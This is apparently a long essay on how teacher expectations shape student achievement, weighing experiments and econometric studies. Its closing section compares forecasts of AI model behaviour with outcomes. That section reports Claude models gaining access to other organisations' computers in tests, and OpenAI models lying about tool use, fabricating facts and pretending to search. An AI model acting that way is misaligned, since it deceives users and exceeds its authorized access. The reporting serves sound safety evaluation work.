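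Jussim replies that a teacher who could not have caused a difference perceives it accurately. His definition of accuracy excludes only agreement between belief and achievement that the teacher's own belief produced. Nora's sixth-grade teacher first met her in September and had no part in what happened in first grade. Whether the teacher is right about Nora in October depends on how strong a student she is then, not on how she became strong.

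This works as a defence of the word "accuracy", and it keeps the question answerable, since no study could trace every difference between students back to its origin. But it doesn't settle how much of what the sixth-grade teacher accurately sees was caused by earlier teachers' mistakes.

We can roughly estimate how large that part might be from the worked example. There, ratings differ from what students' records predict by about .71 of a standard deviation, and with a path coefficient of .147, this shifts June scores by about .105 of a standard deviation. Suppose the same shift occurred in each of the five grades before sixth, and none of it faded. If each teacher's misjudgments were unrelated to the others', they would together account for about 5% of the variation in achievement at the start of sixth grade. If all five teachers misjudged the same students in the same direction, the shifts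 would add up and could account for more than a quarter.

So the objection is weak if teachers make separate mistakes and much stronger if they share them. Teachers are likely to share a mistake when it comes from a common stereotype or a wrong diagnosis in the student's file. Even if the larger figure were right, other causes would account for most of the differences between students. That figure is probably too high, because it uses the uncorrected coefficient and assumes that the effects last.

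Jussim's reply also depends on considering one teacher at a time. In Merton's example, a white worker who had just joined a union, and had never voted to keep anyone out, could have defended himself in the same way. He could have said that he saw Black workers breaking strikes and hadn't caused it himself. He would have been right, but the unions as a group had done much to cause the strikebreaking. Jussim's reply is therefore acceptable if the question is whether a particular teacher judges her students well, but not if it is whether teachers as a group create differences between students, because that question also covers what the other teachers did.

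The new union member would also have been wrong to think he had learned something about the character of Black workers, and teachers can make the same mistake. Test scores can confirm that Daniel is behind in mathematics, but they don't show that he lacks talent for it, because the same scores would fit just as well if nobody had ever taught him properly. The Michigan teachers rated talent as well as performance. A high correlation between their talent ratings and later scores shows that they knew which students would do well, but it doesn't show that they knew the reason.

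## Do experiments and natural experiments agree with the classroom correlations?

A regression on school records can't rule out that teachers know something about their students that the records leave out. Researchers can get around this by planting a belief about a student at random, so that it reflects nothing the teacher knows about that student. They can also look for differences in expectations that have little to do with the student, such as one teacher being more hopeful than her colleagues about everyone she teaches.

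### Experiments that planted false expectations

Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, combined 345 experiments on whether people bring about the results they expect. The experiments covered eight areas, most of which had little to do with schools. In many experiments, the person with the expectation was an experimenter, and the outcome was a reaction time, a reading of an inkblot or a rat's behaviour.

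The median effect across the eight areas was large, at *d* = 0.70, or 0.70 of a standard deviation. The averages ranged from 0.14 for laboratory interviews to 1.73 for animal learning. Studies of learning and ability, the area closest to the classroom, averaged 0.54. Of these, 29% found a significant effect in the predicted direction, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unpublished studies with no effect to make the combined result doubtful.

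Expectancy effects exist, but their size is less certain. The median effect size was 0.38 in doctoral dissertations and 0.82 in the other studies. The lower figure is probably closer to the true size, because publication bias affects dissertations less.

Even an exact *d* would be hard to compare with a path coefficient, because *d* depends on how much the researchers' story changed the teacher's belief. With a path coefficient of .15, *d* would be 0.30 if the story shifted the belief by two standard deviations, and zero if the teacher ignored it.

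#### What two weeks of contact did

Raudenbush reviewed 18 experiments on whether teacher expectations affect IQ and proposed that their results disagreed so much because teachers find researchers' information less credible when they already know the children. Consistent with this, the effect on IQ nearly vanished when teachers had already known their students for about two weeks when they received the information.

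The documentation for metafor, a package for the statistics program R, includes a reanalysis that fits a line to the effects by weeks of prior contact between teachers and children. The estimated effect is about 0.41 of a standard deviation for teachers who had not yet met the children, 0.25 after one week, 0.09 after two, and slightly below zero for longer contact. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, the effect falls from about six points with no prior contact to a little over one point after two weeks.

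The accuracy account predicts this pattern. On the first day of term, a list of promising names is nearly all the information a teacher has about her students. Two weeks later she has marked Nora's homework and heard her answer questions. If the researchers' label counts for as much as one piece of work, and she has seen ten pieces, the label is only an eleventh of her evidence. Her own observations outweigh the false belief before it can have much effect, and most teachers have this kind of evidence for most of the year.

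The finding shows that teachers who know their students resist what researchers tell them, but not that they resist because their own view is already accurate. A stubborn teacher with a wrong first impression would resist just as firmly. To conclude that accuracy explains the resistance, we also need the naturalistic evidence that teachers' ratings follow achievement.

The weeks of contact were also not assigned at random. A researcher who gives teachers the names in November leaves less of the school year for the labels to have an effect, whatever the teachers believe. The experiments also differed in whether the testers knew which children had the label and whether the children took the test alone or in a group, both of which the data record, according to RDocumentation. With 18 experiments, it is hard to separate the effects of all these differences. Still, the drop is steep and comes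 within two weeks, a small part of a school year, so it fits the credibility explanation better than lost time.

#### More recent experiments

The experiment in *Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations achievement motivation academic achievement and creativity* also gave teachers false information, in this case about junior high school students. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that their students had either high or low potential, and left them believing it for one semester. They estimated that 45% of the effect on achievement passed through the students' motivation. This indirect effect was 0.15, which implies a total effect of about 0.33.

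That is larger than most coefficients from naturalistic studies, but the comparison is between teachers the researchers had encouraged and teachers they had discouraged, which is a wider gap than between a label and no label. The 45% is less certain than the total because the researchers randomized what teachers heard, not how motivated the students were, so anything that raised both motivation and achievement would inflate it.

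In *Great Expectations?*, Asim, Jain and Khandelwal tested a slightly different question, whether it helps students to hear what a teacher expects of them. They randomly assigned students to four groups. The first received a message expressing a high expectation of their performance, and the second received the same message and a classmate to encourage them. The third received only information about their past performance, and the fourth received no message.

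Hearing a high expectation raised students' mathematics scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Receiving information about their past performance raised scores by 0.18, and the difference was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may have come from getting any personal message. The best evidence for a separate effect of expectations is that students who happened to receive more ambitious ones gained more. Because the messages went straight to students, the trial can't show how much of a teacher's private opinion reaches them in an ordinary year.

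### Two teachers who disagree about the same student

In *Teacher Expectations Matter*, the economists Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018) found a natural substitute for the random label in a US government survey of students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Each student's mathematics teacher and English teacher each said how far they expected the student to go in school, and the survey followed the students until 2012. The main analysis covers 6,060 students.

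The teachers were too hopeful. They expected 64% of the students to complete a four-year college degree, but only 45% did. The two teachers also disagreed about just over a fifth of the students, usually over whether a student who started college would finish.

Suppose Nora's mathematics teacher expects her to finish college and her English teacher doesn't. Both know her grades, and both have probably heard about her family. If they disagree only because one teacher is more hopeful or caught Nora on a good day, the difference in their expectations is almost as good as randomly assigned. Researchers can then test whether students with one more teacher who expects them to finish college do so more often than similar students without one.

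They put both teachers' answers into one regression, so each answer controls for what both teachers know about the student. They also controlled for ninth-grade marks, test scores, sex, race, family income and the mother's education, and compared students within the same school. A mathematics teacher who expected a student to get a degree raised the student's chance of getting one by 13 percentage points, and an English teacher who expected it raised the chance by 14.

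Those figures compare a flat yes with a flat no. Papageorge and colleagues consider a shift of 10 or 20 percentage points in the teacher's confidence more realistic. A rise of 20 points would increase the student's chance of a degree by about 2.8 points, from 45% to nearly 48%. In *The Power of Teacher Expectations*, an earlier Education Next article for general readers, Gershenson and Papageorge also compared a yes with a no. They gave similar figures for mathematics teachers (12 to 15 points) and higher ones for reading teachers (18 to 20 points).

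Students whose tenth-grade teacher expected them to earn a degree had twelfth-grade marks 0.11 to 0.16 grade points higher and spent 20 to 30 minutes more on homework each week. They also became 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to expect a degree themselves. Kinder recommendation letters alone would not explain the extra homework.

#### Are the disagreements really random?

The design assumes that neither teacher knows something useful about a student that the other doesn't. This assumption would fail if mathematics teachers saw talent for mathematics and English teachers saw talent for English. Papageorge and colleagues checked whether teachers disagreed more about students whose mathematics and reading scores were far apart, and found that they did not. Teachers did disagree more when a student seemed passive or inattentive in only one of the two classes, but controlling for these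 impressions left the estimates unchanged.

A second problem is that two teachers' expectations can each add to the other's forecast without affecting the student, because the teachers make different errors. The share of disagreements implies that the two teachers' yes-or-no answers correlate at about .55. Suppose that expectations have no effect, that the teachers' errors are independent, and that each answer correlates at .50 with finishing college. If b is the weight on each teacher's answer, the equation that splits the correlation is .50 = b + .55 × b, so each answer would have a weight of .32.

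The other controls shrink this false effect because marks and test scores capture much of what both teachers see. In the actual data, adding ninth-grade marks reduced the estimates more than adding any other control. Marks, scores and family background probably don't remove all of the false effect, because they are imperfect controls.

Papageorge and colleagues have two answers. The first is a statistical model that treats each student's real chance of a degree as a hidden quantity, measured imperfectly by the teachers' answers, ninth-grade marks and two test scores that the teachers never saw. The model defines a teacher's bias as the gap between her answer and that hidden chance, and estimates how the bias affects the outcome. In the model, a teacher's yes instead of a no raises a white student's chance of a degree by about 20 percentage points, somewhat more than in the simpler estimate.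 But the model uses one number to represent everything that gets a student through college. If both teachers know that a student's family can't pay the fees, and his marks and scores don't reflect it, the model may count their shared knowledge as shared bias.

Their other answer is to use only the part of each expectation that comes from the teacher's general outlook, measured by what she expected of her other students in the survey. The results were again similar. This measure is rough because the survey had only around four ratings per teacher, and the method works better with more. The survey also didn't identify the teachers, so the researchers had to guess which ratings came from the same person.

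### The same student under different teachers

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) used records of public-school students in grades 3 to 8 in North Carolina from 2007 to 2013. The data covered 16,698 teachers and about 2.5 million observations, each for one student in one subject in one year. Every year the state asked teachers to place each student on one of four levels of mastery, from insufficient to superior. It also gave students multiple-choice tests that the teachers didn't mark, so generous grading can't explain the scores.

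The researchers first use a student fixed effect, which compares each student with herself in different years. If Nora's fourth-grade teacher rated her higher than her fifth-grade teacher did, they ask whether she also did better in fourth grade, relative to other students, than in fifth. Anything about Nora that stays the same, such as her parents or her lasting talent for mathematics, can't explain a difference between the two years.

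Factors that change over time can still bias the estimate. If Nora is ill for much of fifth grade, she will learn less and her teacher will rate her lower, and the low rating will seem to have caused the low score. To address this, Hill and Jones used an instrument, which is something that shifts the teacher's expectation but can affect the test score only through that expectation. They used the teacher's general optimism, measured by how far her ratings in other years exceeded what her students' earlier scores, backgrounds and classmates would predict. Nora's illness can't affect how her teacher rated different children three years earlier.

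A teacher one standard deviation more optimistic than average rated the same student about .098 of a level higher, and the student scored about .0066 of a standard deviation higher. Dividing the score difference by the rating difference gives the instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of a full level, .067 of a standard deviation.

The estimates fall sharply as the comparison gets stricter.

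| What the comparison holds fixed | Test score difference per level, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Subject, grade and year | .837 |
| The same, and last year's test score | .281 |
| Each student compared with herself | .076 |
| The same, using only the teacher's general optimism, with teacher and class characteristics | .067 |

One level is about 1.25 standard deviations of the ratings, so multiplying each figure by about .8 gives a standardized weight. The raw figure becomes .68, which is within Jussim's range for raw correlations. Controlling for last year's score lowers it to .23, and the strictest version lowers it to .05. The usual method of subtracting the strictest figure from the raw one would attribute about 92% of the link to accuracy.

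That percentage makes teachers look more accurate than they would be in October, because they gave their ratings at the end of the year, just after the test and before seeing the scores, when they knew far more about their students. The timing probably also explains part of the fall from .23 to .05, since a spring rating reflects a year of knowledge that last year's score can't capture. But the fall is still a reason for caution about any study that controls for a single earlier test and attributes the remaining association to teacher influence.

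#### Does optimism affect scores only through expectations?

The instrument fails if optimistic teachers help students in some other way, such as by explaining the material better. Hill and Jones found that their measure of optimism was unrelated to teachers' sex, race, experience, qualifications or record of raising test scores. They also ran a placebo test using the expectations of next year's teacher, which can't affect this year's score. An ordinary regression with student fixed effects failed the test, showing a false effect of .070. With the instrument, the estimate was .008.

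The ordinary regression's failure matters beyond this study because it used better controls than most naturalistic studies have. It still found that the opinion of next year's teacher "affected" a test the student had taken before meeting her. That teacher was presumably seeing real qualities in the student that the controls had missed.

However, .067 may be too low. Hill and Jones controlled for each teacher's record of raising scores, so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of good teaching for the effect of optimism. If optimism itself raises scores, it helped create that record, and controlling for the record removes some of optimism's effect. Before this and the other adjustments, the more optimistic teachers did have clearly better records. Nobody can tell from these data how much of that difference came from their optimism and how much from skill that gave them good reason to be optimistic.

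The late ratings could also miss some influence, because teachers have had a year to correct mistaken beliefs. To get an earlier rating, Hill and Jones looked at the roughly 3% of students who had the same teacher two years running. The rating from the end of the first year had an effect of about .18 on the second year's score. But the plausible range runs from roughly zero to .38, so this is only weak evidence that early expectations matter more.

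### Random assignment and the view from the next desk

Two recent studies of mathematics scores measured teacher expectations by asking students. A student's own answer could mislead, because a confident student may assume that her teacher believes in her, and confidence could raise her score by itself. In the first study, with 16,176 students, the researchers used her classmates' perceptions instead. They call what they measured "reflected potential", meaning how much students think their teacher believes in their potential.

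Using classmates' answers removes the worry about Nora's own confidence, but a school might still give its strongest classes to its most encouraging teachers. The second study addressed this by using 188 class sections to which teachers had been randomly assigned. In these studies, reflected potential predicted gains in test scores up to three years later. The effects were about as large as those of well-known influences on achievement, such as family background and the quality of instruction. Students' attitudes accounted for part of the link, because students who thought their teacher believed in them were less likely to dismiss schoolwork as unimportant.

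"Similar to family background" does not have to mean large when the outcome is a gain in scores, because last year's score already reflects most of what a student's family has done for her. Even family income can therefore have a modest weight in predicting how much she improves.

The study randomly assigned students to teachers, but it didn't randomly assign the teachers' beliefs. The more hopeful teachers may also have taught better, as in the comparisons by Rubie-Davies and Hattie, although random assignment rules out that the better students went to them. With 188 sections, a correlation between a teacher's reflected potential and the class's average gain would need to reach about .14 to be significant, so the design can't measure a small effect precisely.

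### How do the sizes compare?

The results of the two large economic studies can be converted to the scale used in the naturalistic studies. In the survey of tenth-graders, both the expectation and the outcome are yes-or-no variables. Given how many students were in each category, an effect of 13 or 14 percentage points corresponds to a standardized weight of about .13.

| Evidence | Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation of expectation |
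|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic studies, usual range | Achievement, mostly at the end of the year | .10 to .20 |
| Naturalistic studies, weighted mean | The same | .07 |
| Papageorge and colleagues | College degree by 2012 | about .13 |
| Hill and Jones | State test at the end of the year | about .05 |

In standard deviations, the college result is near the bottom of the usual range for naturalistic studies. It seems much larger than the test result partly because a degree matters more than a few marks on a test, and partly because the published figure describes a teacher changing from not expecting a degree to expecting one. The North Carolina estimate is below the naturalistic range and close to the weighted mean, which is consistent with the suspicion that small published studies overstate the effect.

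The designs disagree more about how long the influence lasts. *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy* describes self-fulfilling prophecies in the experiments as generally "small, fragile, and fleeting". Hill and Jones also found that the influence was fleeting, with no trace of a teacher's expectations in the following year's scores. Yet a tenth-grade teacher's expectation still predicted degrees a decade later. Both findings can be true if small gains in mathematics fade but decisions such as applying to college have lasting effects. The long-run estimate may also include more of what teachers already knew about their students, because fixed effects and a placebo test were available for yearly scores but not for a degree, which a student earns at most once.

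Teachers' expectations probably have a small influence on test scores, between .05 and .15 for a difference of one standard deviation in the expectation. The influence on college completion may be at the upper end of that range. The planted-expectation experiments allow for a larger influence when a teacher has never met the students, and a much smaller one once she has. The strong constructivist view requires the North Carolina estimate to be badly wrong. The raw link between expectations and achievement is .68, so influence would have to exceed .34, more than six times what Hill and Jones found, for accuracy to explain less than half of it.

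## How much does the remaining influence matter, and for which students?

Most naturalistic studies find a path coefficient between .10 and .20 for teacher expectations. If two students have identical records but the teacher rates one of them a standard deviation higher, that student would score 1.5 to 3 points higher on the imaginary June test, which has a standard deviation of 15 points.

A few points matter most to a student near a cut-off, so the table also shows who scores in the upper half. The table is based on four assumptions: the whole coefficient is a real effect, scores follow a bell curve, the regression explains 60% of the variation in June scores, and the controls explain half the variation in ratings.

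| Path coefficient | Points gained by a student overrated by one standard deviation | Chance that this student finishes in the upper half, if the record predicts an average score | Students per hundred who would change halves if ratings simply followed records |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | 1.5 | 56% | about 2 |
| .15 | 2.25 | 59% | about 3 |
| .20 | 3 | 62% | 4 or 5 |

Without the overrating, the chance in the third column would be 50%. The last column is lower because it counts all students, and most of them finish too far from the middle for a few points to matter. Large misjudgments are also uncommon. In a class of 25, a teacher would overrate about two students by a standard deviation and underrate about two others by as much. "Overrated" means rated above what the record predicts, so it includes students whose teacher is right and whose record is incomplete.

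### Is an effect of this size small?

Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* describes self-fulfilling prophecies as, on average, "weak, fragile, and fleeting". He thinks the evidence is against each step of an argument set out in Jussim (2007), *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*: stereotypes are widely shared and mostly wrong, they give teachers false expectations, and those expectations repeatedly hold back the same groups of students. He adds that students' own goals help them resist false expectations. He still accepts that self-fulfilling prophecies play a modest part in social inequality.

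Other researchers accept numbers like these but disagree with calling them "weak". *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* argues that even a correlation of .05, though very small for explaining a single event, is "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run". In a school system with a million students, three in every hundred means that 30,000 students finish in a different half because of what their teachers thought of them.

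However, about half of those 30,000 would have moved up. Errors that fall evenly on everyone are unfair to individuals, but they don't widen the gap between rich and poor students. Errors widen that gap only if teachers underrate poor students more than rich ones.

*The Role of Teachers' Expectations in the Association between Children's SES*, a study of 3,948 kindergarten children in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, gives an idea of how much this adds. Among otherwise similar children with the same September test scores, teachers' expectations were .22 of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation increase in family background (education, jobs and income). Expectations had a weight of .17 in predicting language scores in May. Multiplying the two gives about .04 of a standard deviation, or just over half a point on the imaginary test.

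The correlation between family background and May language scores was .39, so this extra optimism about richer children could explain about a tenth of it. That may be an overestimate, because the teachers answered in February, after five months with the children, and could have noticed learning that happened after the September test.

Studies of one person's influence on another may also miss effects that add up across many people, according to a research grant listed on Grantome. Jussim replies that, in classrooms, the usual .10 to .20 already captures the combined effect of different teachers over the period studied. He is right to the extent that the teachers agree, because one teacher's rating then stands in for her colleagues' opinions. If they disagree, a study of one teacher misses the others' influence. In the survey of tenth-graders, Papageorge and colleagues put the English and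 mathematics teachers' expectations into one regression and found that the two mattered about equally. The combined influence on a student with several teachers may therefore be larger than a single coefficient suggests.

### The search for powerful prophecies

Even if the average effect is small, the effects on some students could be large. The Michigan researchers looked for such effects, and the subtitle of the 1996 chapter by Jussim, Eccles and Madon refers to a "quest for the powerful self-fulfilling prophecy".

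*The Magnitude of Teacher Expectation Effects* (Li, 2016) reviews findings from nearly 2,000 seventh-graders in mathematics. The coefficient for the effect of teacher expectations on standardized test scores was .37 among African American students and .14 among European American students. It was .25 among students from lower social classes and .11 among those from higher ones. Girls were no more affected than boys. On an imaginary test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an African American student whom the teacher underrated by one standard deviation would lose about 5.6 points, and a European American student about 2.1.

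A year later, Madon, Jussim and Eccles found a strong tendency for teachers' perceptions of sixth-graders to predict achievement better among low achievers than among high achievers. Li reports that the effect was also considerably stronger for students who thought they were bad at mathematics. Madon and her colleagues suggested that low achievers may find school "consistently difficult and unpleasant". If such students have little confidence, they may be readier to accept the teacher's view of them, good or bad.

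The effect may also look weaker among high achievers because tests have a maximum score, even if teachers influence all students equally. A strong student whom the teacher overrates may learn more, but her score can barely rise if she was already getting nearly everything right.

#### How far can these subgroup results be trusted?

The race comparison depends on few students. If about 150 of the seventh-graders were African American, which fits the make-up of the districts, the coefficient of .37 would have a margin of error of about .14, so the true value could be anywhere from .23 to .51. The gap between the coefficients of .37 and .14 would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance in a single planned comparison.

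But many of the students shared a teacher, and allowing for that could reduce the gap to about two standard errors. It also may not have been a single planned comparison. With three kinds of rating, two outcomes and three ways of dividing the students (by sex, class and race), there are 18 possible comparisons. If they were independent and the groups did not really differ, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be about 60%. The real figure would be lower because the ratings overlap. Still, when researchers search for large effects, the largest one they find is probably an overestimate.

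The findings on race, class and achievement point the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But they are not three independent confirmations, because all the students came from the same project and many probably belonged to more than one of the groups.

Noise in the earlier test can also make the coefficient differ between groups. Suppose the true coefficient is .04 for everyone, but last year's test has a reliability of .90 for most students and only .80 for low achievers, who guess more often. With the other true relationships from the worked example, a researcher would find a coefficient of about .15 for most students and .24 for low achievers. That gap of about .09 equals most of the difference between the two social classes in Michigan, even though teachers in this example influence both groups equally.

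### Did later studies find the same groups?

Teachers' expectations mostly predicted later outcomes more strongly for students from poorer families. Li describes a study by Hinnant and colleagues of nearly 1,000 children, in which teachers' expectations predicted later mathematics scores with a weight of .20 for children from poor families, .12 for those from average-income families and .04 for those from rich families. In a study of more than 4,000 tenth-graders, teachers' expectations about college were most closely linked to what happened after high school for students from poorer families. Sorhagen (2013), in *Early Teacher Expectations Disproportionately Affect Poor Children's High School Performance*, compared first-grade teachers' misjudgments with the same children's test scores at age 15. The link was stronger for poorer children in mathematics, reading comprehension, vocabulary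 and verbal reasoning.

As in Michigan, teachers may know things about their students that the controls miss. This knowledge may be more useful for predicting the achievement of poor children, whose circumstances change more often. If so, poor children would look more susceptible to teacher expectations than they are.

The results for ethnicity are much less consistent. Li cites work by Clark McKown and Rhona Weinstein in which African American children were more affected than white children. The Flemish researchers expected the same for minority children, defined as those with at least one parent who had a foreign nationality at birth, but found the opposite. In mathematics, the coefficient was .16 for the majority and .11 for the minority. In language, the part of the family-background gap that passed through teachers' expectations did not differ reliably between the two groups. They suggest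 that Flemish teachers, most of whom belong to the majority, may be better at encouraging children like themselves.

| Students | Outcome | Disadvantaged group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, seventh grade, by race | Mathematics test | .37 | .14 |
| Flanders, kindergarten, by parents' nationality | Mathematics test | .11 | .16 |
| Michigan, seventh grade, by social class | Mathematics test | .25 | .11 |
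| Hinnant and colleagues, by family income | Later mathematics achievement | .20 | .04 |

The Flemish sample had several hundred minority children, probably many more than the Michigan one, so its result is hard to dismiss. But a Flemish child with a Moroccan or Dutch parent is in a different position from a Black child in Michigan in the 1980s. If the effect depends on stigma, as Jussim suggests, then "minority" is too broad a category, and both results may hold for the students each study sampled.

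The evidence on prior achievement is also mixed. Li reports that in de Boer and colleagues' Dutch study, teachers' misjudgments were more closely linked to results for low achievers after one year, but for high achievers after five years. A 2012 study found that expectations predicted mathematics achievement equally well whatever students' earlier grades, though all its schools served poor areas. Of the three Michigan findings, the one about social class has therefore held up best.

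### Do high expectations help more than low ones harm?

Madon and her colleagues found that teachers' overestimates predicted achievement more strongly than their underestimates did, whereas many early researchers had assumed that low expectations caused most of the harm. If this pattern holds, low achievers would gain more from a teacher who overestimated them than they would lose from one who underestimated them. But Madon and her colleagues describe the pattern in their abstract as "much weaker" than the difference between low and high achievers, so it gives little basis for advising teachers.

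Jussim's summaries of the evidence have varied. In an encyclopedia entry dated November 2007, he writes that the best evidence suggests teacher expectations help students more than they harm them. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, dated six weeks later, he says there is about as much evidence that high expectations help low achievers as that low expectations harm them. In his later book, he calls the question unclear. His own studies had found some of the largest helpful effects, but several other studies had found more harm than help.

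The evidence of harm comes from several countries. Li reports that McKown and Weinstein found African American children especially vulnerable to low expectations, and that researchers in New Zealand found the same of Māori students. In Germany, Gentrup and colleagues found that first-graders lost more in reading when teachers underrated them than they gained when teachers overrated them.

The sociologist Hua-Yu Sebastian Cherng found that tenth-graders whose mathematics and English teachers underestimated them had lower grade averages in every racial group, according to the Fordham Institute's *The effects of racial and ethnic teacher bias on student achievement*. The effect was smaller for Black students than for white, Latino or Asian students. Because teachers award the grades, some of the effect may be harsh marking rather than lost learning.

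Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide who is underrated. De Boer and colleagues compared each teacher's expectation with the one predicted by the student's talent, effort and achievement. In a regression, these gaps average zero, so some students always count as overrated, even in a school where teachers underestimate most students. Some of those "overrated" students would be ones whom teachers judged correctly. A finding that high expectations help would then mean only that accurate expectations do less harm than low ones. To tell whether high expectations help or low ones harm, researchers need an independent measure of how accurate each expectation is.

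### Does the influence last?

Jussim reports that four studies, including one by Smith, Jussim and Eccles in 1999, have tested whether the effects of teacher expectations build up from year to year in classrooms. None found that they do, and all four found at least some fading. His explanation is that big errors are rare, so few students face the same one year after year. Build-up could make small effects large. In his example, teachers raise one student's IQ by three points a year and lower another's by three, so two students who began as equals end up 36 points apart after six years. Some influence does last, since he also cites evidence that sixth-grade teachers' expectations still had effects in twelfth grade. *Exploring Longitudinal Changes in Teacher Expectancy Effects on Children's Mathematics Achievement* found that effects grew between kindergarten and eighth grade, but it compared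 teachers in different grades, so the effect of any one teacher could still fade. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Confronting the Problem of Teachers’ Low Expectations for Black Students* describes the same study of 20,000 students as showing that expectations predicted achievement one to three years ahead. The study also supports Jussim's explanation, since teachers' expectations of a student at one point were not significantly related to teachers' expectations at the next.

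### What does a small average hide?

If one student in ten had a coefficient of .37 and the other nine had .14, the average would be about .16. In a study that reported only the average, all ten would appear to be well within the usual range.

The influence also varies by teacher. Jussim reports stronger self-fulfilling prophecies among teachers who are dogmatic or slow to change their minds, which makes sense because a false expectation has little effect once the teacher has corrected it. Li describes how the psychologist Elisha Babad identified such people. He asked trainee physical education teachers to score two children's drawings, supposedly one by a child from a well-off family and one by a child from a poor family. Both came from a test manual that scored the "well-off" child's drawing three points higher, so Babad counted any difference beyond those three points as bias. About a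 sixth of the trainees scored the drawings objectively, half were mildly biased and a quarter were highly biased. The highly biased trainees were also more likely to describe themselves as objective, so asking teachers whether they are biased would not identify them.

These were trainees judging invented children, whereas Margaret Kuklinski and Rhona Weinstein studied real elementary classrooms and asked the children how their teacher treated high and low achievers. According to Li, teachers' expectations explained 9 to 18% of the variation in achievement where children reported very different treatment, and 1 to 5% where they reported similar treatment. If these percentages are what expectations explained beyond the other predictors, and those predictors explained half the variation in expectations, the path coefficients would be about .42 to .60 in the first kind of classroom and .14 to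 .32 in the second.

Some of that difference may come from the students, since a teacher whose class has a wider range of ability has more reason to treat children differently. But if the lowest figure in the first set is a real effect, a student in such a classroom whose teacher underrated her by one standard deviation would lose more than six points on the imaginary test, compared with two points if the coefficient were .14.

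## How well does earlier model behaviour predict what AI developers will see next?

When Nora starts sixth grade, her teacher can read her own file, but a company about to release a new AI model mostly has records of earlier models and must judge how closely the new one will resemble them. A few researchers have made numerical predictions of this kind and compared them with what happened.

Some of these forecasts are about capability (what a model can do), and others are about conduct (what it tends to do). A model that can break into a computer may never do so unasked, so accuracy in one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee accuracy in the other.

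### Where do developers' expectations come from?

Developers rely heavily on how earlier models did in safety tests. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low, and argued that the same judgment applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the current ones. It also notes as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

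Developers also monitor a model while they train it. This evidence is about the new model itself, so it is more like a teacher's first weeks with a student than the student's file.

Finally, developers have records of models in use. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. Better results on those tests then coincided with safer behaviour in use.

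Records of earlier model behaviour can have gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real computers. The search found three cases. A fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

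### Forecasts of capability

Many people have published forecasts of AI capability that can be checked against later results. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
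| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's first two forecasts were already more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

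The forecasters made a systematic error, like a teacher who underrates her whole class. They knew that scores would rise but nearly always underestimated how fast. Todd attributes his own errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Earlier capability was therefore a better guide than the forecasts suggest, provided forecasters relied on the most recent part of the record. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and Todd's list is one person's selection.

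### Forecasts of conduct in ordinary use

Far fewer people have checked forecasts of model behaviour against what happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the most thorough attempt. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model the same way.

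The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a blind test. The researchers revised these forecasts after the release but finalised them before looking at the actual rates. They compared forecasts with actual rates for the earlier releases retrospectively.

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. One of OpenAI's standard tests, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where its prompts drew no bad replies from any of the models, so it could not detect a change.

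A harder baseline to beat was the assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, which is like expecting Nora to repeat last year's marks. The table gives the rates for six of the 20 behaviours, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
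| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rate. It predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search; the actual rate was 21 times the predicted one.

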